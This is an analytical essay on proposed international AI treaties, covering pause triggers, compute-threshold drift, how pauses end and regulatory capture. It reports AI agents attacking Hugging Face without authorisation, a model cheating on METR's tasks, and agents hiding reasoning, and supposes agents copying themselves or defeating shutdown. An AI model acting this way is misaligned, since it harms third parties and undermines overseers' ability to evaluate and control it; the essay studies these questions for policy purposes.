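Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls the attack a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. One of METR's investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Amodei's forecast of a far more destructive swarm within six to twelve months assumes that capabilities will keep rising and that misalignment will stay about the same. There is plenty of evidence for the first assumption, but Kapoor and Narayanan dispute the second because they expect better methods of control to arrive alongside better agents.

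They describe the safety community as fearing the reverse, that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Which view is right will affect the quality of future evidence. METR could say what the agents were trying to do because it could read their reasoning. If later agents hide theirs, investigators will understand the next incident less well, even if it is more serious.

Others think "rogue AI" is a frightening name for an ordinary failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The ethics scholars similarly complain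 that talk of rogue AI excuses its makers. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) thinks the real lesson is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

A Breakthrough Journal article sees little evidence that the agents that intruded on Hugging Face acted of their own volition. That may be right, but the case for a treaty doesn't depend on the agents having wills of their own. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion either way, and the article accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Perrow's term "normal accidents" is not very reassuring either. If such accidents are almost inevitable in complex systems, more capable agents will have them too.

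Opponents of regulation tend to trust the market to correct the problem. According to Sinha's column, the investor David Sacks argues that legal liability already makes misalignment expensive, and two chief executives added that customers will abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha replies that the agents attacked a third party, not a customer, so no customer's choice would have prevented the attack. He thinks liability is the right instrument but notes that it applies only after the harm. That may be good enough for a break-in at one company, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue.

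### Whether a trigger answers the objection

Treaty advocates answer the charge that they want to act on speculation by pointing out that a conditional treaty postpones a burdensome pause until evidence of danger arrives. In the earlier illustration, where the danger has a 20% chance of being real, an immediate pause would have an 80% chance of being unnecessary. A perfectly reliable trigger would start the pause only if the danger were real.

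In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning without a treaty. They recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to act later. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 456* (2026), their proposals would require companies to publish information about their systems and report some of it to a government agency, and audits would follow. Winter and Bullock think the stakes justify spending heavily on this even though the return is uncertain. Much of what they want resembles a conditional treaty's standing duties without the promise to pause, which critics dislike most. This suggests that a government could keep its options open without making that promise.

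Critics reply that the trigger already assumes the theory in dispute. Somebody has to decide that auditors will look for signs of loss of control rather than, say, the spread of surveillance, and that a certain test result means catastrophe is near. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, so in their view passing the threshold is evidence only that a model can pass a test. They also worry about the standing apparatus. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years, whereas other powerful digital technologies with both good and bad uses will follow AI. Powers that governments take for AI could permanently expand their control over what people may build, publish and research.

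This answer only partly succeeds. Every search for a danger starts from some theory about where to look, but astronomers who scan for asteroids haven't prejudged whether one will hit. Watching for a danger requires much less confidence in the theory behind it than stopping work does, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to monitor AI's failures. Drafters could also address the worry that audits would become permanent by letting them lapse after some years unless states voted to renew them in light of new research. The automatic pause is harder to defend because it turns a disputed interpretation of a test into a legal duty.

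A trigger based on behaviour would require fewer assumptions than one based on capability. States might agree, for example, to pause if agents attacked outsiders without authorisation. Sceptics and advocates both accept that this happened in July 2026, so such a trigger would already have been met. But Kapoor and Narayanan responded by calling for better controls, while Amodei called for a slowdown. More evidence of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much evidence should be enough to stop training.

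### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that research could resolve, yet they think it unlikely that evidence will settle the differences between the two worldviews or that experts will reach a consensus. Perhaps they mean that research can answer particular questions while people still disagree about what the answers together imply. Their own views did change after the summer of 2026, though mostly about how careful companies are and how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks.

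They attribute the Hugging Face break-in to the neglect of known control methods, so a similar break-in at a company that had used those methods would be strong evidence against their view and ought to move them further. An agent that copied itself to outside computers and kept running there, or one that defeated a serious attempt to shut it down, would be stronger evidence. So would clear evidence that AI can carry out open-ended research by itself. They reported in August 2026 that agents could not yet do this.

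Treaty advocates should become less worried if companies gave much more capable agents real work for several years and controls held under independent testing. They should also worry less if developers could explain misbehaviour and reliably remove it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause.

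Both sides can explain away evidence against their view. An advocate can attribute a year without incidents to AI systems having learned to hide dangerous behaviour, and a sceptic can blame any incident on bad engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together. These would be most useful if both sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds. A treaty would also have to say whether training may continue during a full investigation of an incident, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months.

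## Whether triggers and limits can be written in advance

Even if sceptics and advocates agreed on how much evidence would justify stopping, diplomats would still have to turn that agreement into definitions and thresholds that make sense years later, for AI systems nobody has built yet. Critics expect them to fail because definitions are hard to change once states have ratified them, thresholds go out of date, and a restriction that everyone meant to be temporary may turn out to have no way to lift it. People who take the danger very seriously can share this worry, since a badly written trigger could miss what they fear.

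Some proposed definitions are already out of date. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI wanted its threshold to include models expected to exceed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone can now download a more capable model. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets separate limits for a model's first training run and for later ones, but acknowledges in a note that AlphaGo, the leading Go program of 2016, doesn't fit cleanly into this scheme. Categories written in 2025 may also fit the systems of 2034 badly. Scher and colleagues already see early signs of change, because some recent models perform better by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that computation.

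### How a compute threshold drifts

A compute threshold is the easiest limit to write down, and anyone can calculate how it goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the compute that developers need for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a limit that starts at 1e24 FLOP holds capability constant only if, after *t* years, officials have lowered it to

1e24 / *g*ᵗ.

Scher and colleagues put *g* at about 3, based on a 2024 study of past progress. After four years, the limit would have to fall from 1e24 FLOP to about 1.2e22 (1e24 divided by 3^4), which is close to the 1e22 at which MIRI's draft starts to require reports. By then, a run barely large enough to report could match the capability of one that the draft forbade on the first day. If *g* is 6, this would take about two and a half years.

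Neither rate is certain. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post from November 2025, says that newer data suggest a trend much faster than 3 times a year but gives no figure, so 6 is only an illustration. At 2 times a year, the limit would take more than six years to fall to a hundredth of its starting value, and at 10 times it would take two. Progress can also come in jumps that an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress in one step. After another such jump, officials would have to cut a 1e24 limit to about 1.4e23 at once, perhaps with little warning.

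Improving algorithms would weaken a fixed compute limit even before a treaty took effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the post. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 1e24 FLOP would after two years achieve what took 9e24 FLOP in 2025. That is nearly twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI then counted as near the frontier. MIRI's researchers say they are gambling that 1e24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence.

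The inspections would have to tighten as well. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips uninspected, and MIRI calculates that a 1e24 FLOP run on such a cluster would take 730 days, long enough that someone might notice. A 1.2e22 FLOP run would take nine days. If inspectors cut the permitted cluster size by a factor of 3 each year to keep up with the trend, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They don't know whether anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

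MIRI's draft restricts the research on better training methods that causes the drift, and Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that monitored runs use only approved methods. If this worked perfectly, *g* would fall to 1 and the threshold would stay accurate. Under a conditional treaty that doesn't restrict research until its trigger is met, the threshold would keep drifting until then.

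An outdated compute threshold does less harm when a treaty uses it only to select models for institutes to test, rather than to cap training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using thresholds as this kind of filter, because some large models are harmless, some small ones are dangerous, and the link between compute and risk may gradually weaken. If the filter is set too low, some developers face an unnecessary audit, but a cap at that level would forbid useful work. If the threshold is too high, either a filter or a cap could let a dangerous model through.

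### When a model has both crossed the line and not crossed it

Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but not the resulting model's capability, which matters more. MIRI's researchers warn that by the time anyone has measured capability, the dangerous model already exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes this as a conflict between accuracy and verifiability in setting conditions for ending restrictions. Drafters face the same conflict when they choose a trigger.

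Whether a model crosses a treaty's trigger can depend on how its test is scored, as METR's results from June 2026 show. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a treaty had set its trigger at 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below it on the first score and above it on the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress.

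Drafters could decide beforehand how to score cheating, but each option has a drawback. Counting it as failure makes a model that cheats a lot look weaker, so the model might stay under the trigger, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face started by looking for ways to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. If testers exclude those attempts, they judge the model only on the tasks where it didn't cheat. Someone writing a trigger a few years earlier might also not have thought to include a rule on cheating.

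Scholefield and colleagues also note that small changes to the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's test results. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what result would convince policymakers, then designing a test around it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would persuade far more people than a time horizon, but it would be slow, and it's hard to think of an equivalent for loss of control.

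Another answer, proposed by Miotti and a co-author, is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, instead of requiring regulators to show that it is dangerous. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered a pause unless OpenAI could show that every reasonable score was below 40 hours. This removes the ambiguity but produces more false alarms. Miotti would ideally require developers to explain how their models reach conclusions, but he accepts that they can't yet do so.

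### Manheim's reply

David Manheim thinks this line of criticism asks for details too soon. In *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, he argues that states with a clear and largely shared goal tend to negotiate strong treaties and work out the rules as they go. Governments that wanted to avoid nuclear war signed a series of agreements that each covered part of the problem, including nuclear tests in 1963, the spread of weapons in 1968 and missiles in 1972. In 2021, by contrast, states agreed that they needed a binding pandemic treaty without agreeing on what it was for, and Manheim, who followed the negotiations closely, says the result contains no real commitments. He thinks those who want to stop unsafe superintelligence do agree on their goal.

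One of Manheim's examples supports the critics. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same aim but a different method. For about two decades they reached no agreement to stop the weapons spreading. Manheim concludes that a complete solution imposed before negotiations rarely works, and for the same reason he doesn't expect MIRI's draft to determine the text of any real treaty. But the episode also shows that parties who share a goal can go years without an agreement because they disagree about method. Manheim admits the world was lucky that nuclear weapons took so long to build, and treaty advocates don't expect AI to develop that slowly.

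Manheim's argument is a good answer to anyone who refuses to begin talks until the text is finished, but it works better for a ban than for a conditional treaty. Under a ban, states promise that nobody will build superintelligence until they are sure it is safe, and the exact FLOP limit is a detail. Under a conditional treaty, states don't know what they have promised until they settle the trigger, so they could start negotiating without one but could hardly sign. Manheim grants that locking in the wrong details is a risk, and replies that delay only leaves less time to explore them. He seems right, because negotiators who had tried several possible triggers on real models would have found the problem with METR's scores before it was in a treaty.

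### Letting officials change the numbers

To keep its numbers current, MIRI's draft lets the Director-General of the new agency immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs inspection or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless an Executive Council of 15 states approves keeping it longer. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Changing the purpose of an article is much harder because all states must accept the amendment, although one that the council recommends also passes if no state rejects it within 90 days.

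Thirty days is easily fast enough to keep up with gradual gains in training efficiency. At a factor of 3 a year, efficiency improves by only about 10% in that time, whereas a limit that states reviewed once a year would be three times too loose by the next meeting. The Director-General could respond to a sudden jump the same day, before companies had time to rush through a training run. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. It is also normal to delegate revisions to officials, as the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed all did.

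The drawback is that very few people decide. The Director-General alone can impose a new limit on every signatory for a month. Ten council members form a quorum, so six votes can be enough to keep it. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General may impose the same change again after the council has refused it. Exempting an activity such as medical AI is harder, because the council needs a two-thirds majority. Scher and colleagues' later version would begin with a council of just the United States and China, partly because a smaller group can change the rules faster. Every other signatory would then be bound by limits that two rivals had chosen, and if relations between those two broke down, the limits might not change at all.

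### Expert bodies and later protocols

The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty leaves even more open. Its AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. Terms this general are unlikely to go out of date, but the experts may not agree on the specifics. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), researchers asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements and also held a public consultation. Participants mostly agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided on what compute thresholds are for, exactly how to set each type, and how many there should be.

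The institutes are also government bodies. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only a country's own institute may get the deepest access to models developed there, so other countries would have to accept its results. China would have to rely on an American institute's judgement of an American company, and the United States would have to rely on Chinese testers in the same way. China has no official national institute, though researchers have identified five organisations that together do similar work. Given scores of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours, each government could find a defensible reason to prefer the score that let its own company continue.

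Framework conventions postpone the numbers in another way. States first agree on an aim and set up an organisation, then add binding rules in agreements called protocols. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised mainly to study the ozone layer and what damages it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals responsible. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for states to copy this sequence exactly. He would start restrictions in the first stage and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

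Other examples are less encouraging than ozone. The Paris Agreement, which states adopted under the climate framework convention, required new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two legal scholars whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, propose reducing the risk of delay by listing the intended protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. A conditional treaty could begin with audits and incident reports and add the automatic pause once negotiators had tested possible triggers. Until then, however, no state would have promised to pause, which is the promise advocates most want to secure early.

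### What flexibility costs

All these replies keep a treaty up to date by giving someone discretion. A legislature that ratifies MIRI's draft accepts whatever limits the council later chooses. A company that starts a lawful six-month training run can't be sure the run will still be lawful when it ends. Thierer's fear of a global regulator, and Narayanan and Kapoor's question about where supporters of restrictions would stop, apply much more strongly to a treaty like this than to one with fixed numbers.

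A treaty could avoid discretion by lowering its limit according to a formula, say by a factor of 3 every year, but if the right factor were 6, the limit would be 16 times too loose after four years. A compromise would let officials move the limit within a range, perhaps up to tenfold in a year, and require states to approve anything larger. Officials could then keep up with gradual change on their own, and companies would know the largest cut they could face without state approval. Responding to a jump as large as the transformer would use up most of that year's range, but governments should probably be involved at that point anyway.

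Triggers are harder to confine in this way because a pause either begins or it doesn't. Drafters can limit how it begins, for instance by requiring two institutes from different countries to agree. This would make it harder for one government to halt a rival's model on a pretext, but it would also let a government protect its own model.

### How a pause would end

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that builds its own successors, and many readers took it as a call for a global pause. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, points out that the company acknowledges a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what lifts it and who decides, but supplies none. He asks how much safety researchers would have to achieve, and how well people would have to understand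 a model's inner workings, before training could resume. He argues that without such criteria a pause is only a deferral.

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to answer this question. He first looked for precedents in START, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention with its Montreal Protocol. None of them specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Some have a time limit, and most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. The United States used one to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but many members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

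This suggests that states will sign a treaty without agreeing on when it would end. But few governments hope to resume making biological weapons, whereas most signatories of an AI treaty would eventually want the benefits of advanced AI, so they have more reason to ask, before signing, when its limits would end.

Finke grades seven ways of deciding when to relax a compute limit. He asks how accurately each reflects the real risk, how much sovereignty it leaves states, how easily they could verify it, and whether it has worked before.

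| Basis for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A set expiry date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
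| A condition agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

He ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments have come to fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He gives a high grade for accuracy only to progress in preparedness, by which he means safety research and society's readiness, but such progress is difficult to define. In one trial he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If states had ended a pause because of the first trial, they would have relied on a defence that the public could quickly break.

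The simpler conditions for lifting restrictions are open to manipulation. With a fixed deadline, developers could prepare to expand as soon as the restrictions expired, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. If restrictions were instead lifted after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident on purpose. Such a period would also be weak evidence that AI would be safe without restrictions.

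Finke therefore recommends a treaty that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on them in time, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

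This plan's weakness is that a state that wants the treaty to end can create a deadlock by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of some signatories might be enough, but the United States and China are unlikely to let others outvote them. Drift would also loosen the limit during the negotiations. At a factor of 3 a year, a limit held at 1e24 FLOP for five years would end up allowing what takes about 2.4e26 FLOP today. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute limit, so his five years would be more of a slowdown than a pause, and the slowdown would weaken over time.

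MIRI's draft has the opposite default and lasts indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, among other conditions, but they leave the details open. A state may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but few governments would find this exit usable. During that year the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members may still attack its AI hardware if it later seems to be working towards superintelligence.

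A conditional treaty like the Observatory's needs less than either, since its pause applies to one model at a time. Scholefield and colleagues don't describe how such a pause would end, but presumably the institute that stopped the model would have to find the model's risk acceptable, using the same immature tests as before. Its officials would also know that the public would blame them for a catastrophe, but that hardly anyone would notice a pause that lasted a year too long.

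## Whether a treaty would protect the leading companies and states

Many critics suspect that a treaty would protect the companies or states that lead in AI when it takes effect, because whoever decides when a pause starts and ends also decides, in effect, who may build the best AI in the meantime. This suspicion grew in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower development while both companies were seeking enormous sums from investors.

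### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into an academic theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then mainly benefits the industry, because companies have more reason to lobby than their customers do. If a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives four companies $25 million each, few customers will fight over a dollar, but each company will pay lobbyists to keep the rule.

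Stigler thought established companies especially valued the power to keep out new rivals. One of his examples was the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) recalls. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the companies it supervises. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* offers the analogy of drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no maker of generic drugs could complete it.

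The tendency Stigler described has exceptions. Congress began to remove the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares in 1978, although most of the big airlines opposed the change. A treaty should be harder to capture than a national agency, because a company would have to win over several governments, including those of its foreign rivals. But a captured treaty would also be harder to reform, since one legislature could not do it alone.

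### Fixed costs and the evidence from privacy law

Townhall's column argues that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. If an audit cost $20 million, it would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). It would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brought in $100 million.

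But a start-up of that size is unlikely to train a frontier model. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. The audit would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model, which would rarely decide whether a company enters the market. Audit costs matter much more if the treaty also covers small models.

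No conditional AI treaty is in force, so nobody can measure how one affects competition. Some of the best evidence on a comparable question comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what organisations may do with personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. One week after enforcement began, their use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

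The 17% rise is in an index that sums the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Four suppliers with 25% each would score 2,500, and if one grew to 40% while the others shrank to 20%, the score would be 2,800, a rise of 12%. So the change was substantial, but by the end of 2018 the overall fall in use and rise in concentration had faded. The effect lasted only in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

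The study shows that a rule can favour large companies even when lawmakers meant to restrain them. But its numbers are weak evidence about a treaty on frontier training, because the GDPR covers organisations of almost every size, while a compute threshold would cover only a handful of developers. Under the GDPR, websites also had to worry about their suppliers' compliance, which gave them a reason to drop the suppliers they knew least. A treaty could have a similar effect if hospitals and banks bought only models that a safety institute had tested, even though the treaty allowed small untested ones.

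Exempting small projects is the usual remedy. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and noted that California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. His later proposal for a federal law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Observatory's treaty would audit only models above its compute threshold.

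But a compute exemption shrinks if officials keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. If they cut it by a factor of 3 each year, a start-up whose training runs use a tenth of the limit would be covered in about two years, even if its models never got larger. An exemption based on revenue would avoid this, but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

### Licences, and whether a pause freezes the ranking

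A licence can keep entrants out more directly than a fee, because officials can refuse or delay it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are "close to a license to train", since an agency could forbid a company to train a frontier model even without an imminent danger. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had warned in August of long queues at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences.

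Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that regulated industries can stay competitive, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to food safety rules. The comparison is imperfect because frontier AI has so few developers that deterring one entrant could matter a great deal, whereas one fewer restaurant would make little difference to San Francisco. Drafters can at least limit delays, as MIRI's draft treaty does with automatic approval after 30 days, but this does not protect applicants from refusal.

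Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that a rule requiring models with a certain capability to obtain a certain certificate "freezes the rank order at the moment of adoption". Whether it does depends on which companies the rule stops. If one company is a year ahead of another, a treaty that paused only the leader's newest model would let the follower catch up, while one that stopped all training would keep the follower a year behind for as long as the pause lasted.

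The Observatory's treaty pauses one model at a time, so it should narrow the leader's advantage. Amodei says he prefers this too, and that progress on the very best models should slow "while not constraining those who are catching up". Plan A, the deal in *AI 2040*, halts everyone, so it would preserve the ranking at first.

MIRI's draft could protect incumbents even more. The leading companies already own models trained with far more than 1e24 FLOP and could keep selling them, while no newcomer could lawfully use as much compute to train a competing one. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, it would take about four years before a training run of 1e24 FLOP could match a model that had used 1e26, and the draft restricts the research that would produce the improvement. The cap would give incumbents this advantage even though MIRI wants it for safety reasons and its researchers have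 no model to sell. Requiring the owners to license their old models to rivals on fair terms would remove some of the advantage.

### Agreements between competitors

The second step proposed in Amodei's September essay is an agreement between companies on how fast to advance. A footnote mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains why a waiver might be necessary. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements, but they treat others, including a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, as illegal without further inquiry. A promise to slow down together could fall into the second group, and the firm thinks a court would probably not accept safety as a justification.

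Sacks told the two companies to stop pretending that the law must change "so you can form a cartel", in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that they can slow down on their own if they think their unreleased models are too dangerous. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from the opposite political side, calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the biggest developers.

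Executives who meet to discuss how fast to train AI models could end up discussing prices or customers as well. Some kinds of cooperation require much less trust. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told American antitrust agencies that joint work on standards and safety testing is often good for competition. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that antitrust policy could allow joint testing and shared safety information without giving up its main principles. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish companies that jointly fund safety research but choose their own timetables from companies that agree to slow down.

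A treaty itself would not need the waiver that a pact between companies would, because governments would set the limit by law and no company would have to agree with a rival about its pace. Anthropic has already slowed down alone on a small scale, as Sacks advises. In November 2026 it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a company will restrain itself somewhat by choice, but much less than it would accept if its rivals were under the same rule.

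### Who employs the inspectors

Capture can also happen after a treaty enters into force, through the people who apply it. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Sinha points out that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, while the AI company invites and contracts its evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funds from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

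None of this proves that METR's findings were biased, and its report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed a company whose rival is supposedly close to METR. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers or share friends and funders with them. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises a more practical problem, that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. Inspectors are in a weak position when their access depends on a company's goodwill.

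A treaty could deal with much of this by having states pay the inspectors, letting the treaty body assign them, and barring them from working for a company until some years after they inspect it. Legislators could also keep other checks in place, such as product liability. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, but in November he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, a position Zvi supports.

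Sinha argues that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026 weakens the capture argument, because a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. But one government agency can oppose a company while others support it. Amodei has suggested that a qualified agency, such as the American government's testing centre, should set the capability thresholds, and he proposes no values himself. The companies would still supply most of what such an agency knew about their models, so they could influence the thresholds without any corruption.

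### What the companies stood to gain in 2026

Both sides had very large commercial interests. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 from its public offering and private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* values the stake of Anthropic's seven founders at about $150 billion and reports that OpenAI hurried to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing. David Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race.

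A leading company could benefit from slower development because it would keep its position for longer and could spend less on each new model. But Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, Anews reports, with some $70 billion due within a year. A company with commitments this large needs its revenue to grow very quickly, and a long pause might ruin it.

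Opponents had motives too. A cap on training compute would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, as Parekh points out, while capability thresholds would not. Meta was behind the leaders and, in Townhall's view, was the competitor most exposed to their proposals. Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president in August and persuaded him to drop a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. A month later Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay. WGCU lists Nvidia among Anthropic's private investors, so Nvidia also stood to gain from the success of a company whose policy it opposed.

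The Brussels Times concludes that the dividing line between the two camps was "commercial as much as philosophical". If so, neither camp's position is strong evidence of whether pacing is wise. Suppose a company that expects to profit from pacing would endorse it 90% of the time if it were a good policy and 80% of the time if it were a bad one. Its endorsement should then raise someone's estimate of the probability that the policy is good from 50% to only about 53%. Opposition from a company that expects to lose money from pacing is equally weak evidence.

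Amodei's account of the incentives isn't quite consistent. In August he wrote that slowing the very best models hurts the leading companies' business and helps their challengers. In September he promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Perhaps he meant that the leaders would not lose ground to each other, but they could still lose it to everyone behind them. Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. Investors may have thought the slowdown would be profitable or too small to matter.

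A company's support can also fade. The AI Now Institute calls the industry's policy promises "fickle" because companies that said they favoured regulation in 2023 later changed their position. A treaty that depended on their continued support would be fragile, whatever their original motives.

### States with and without frontier AI

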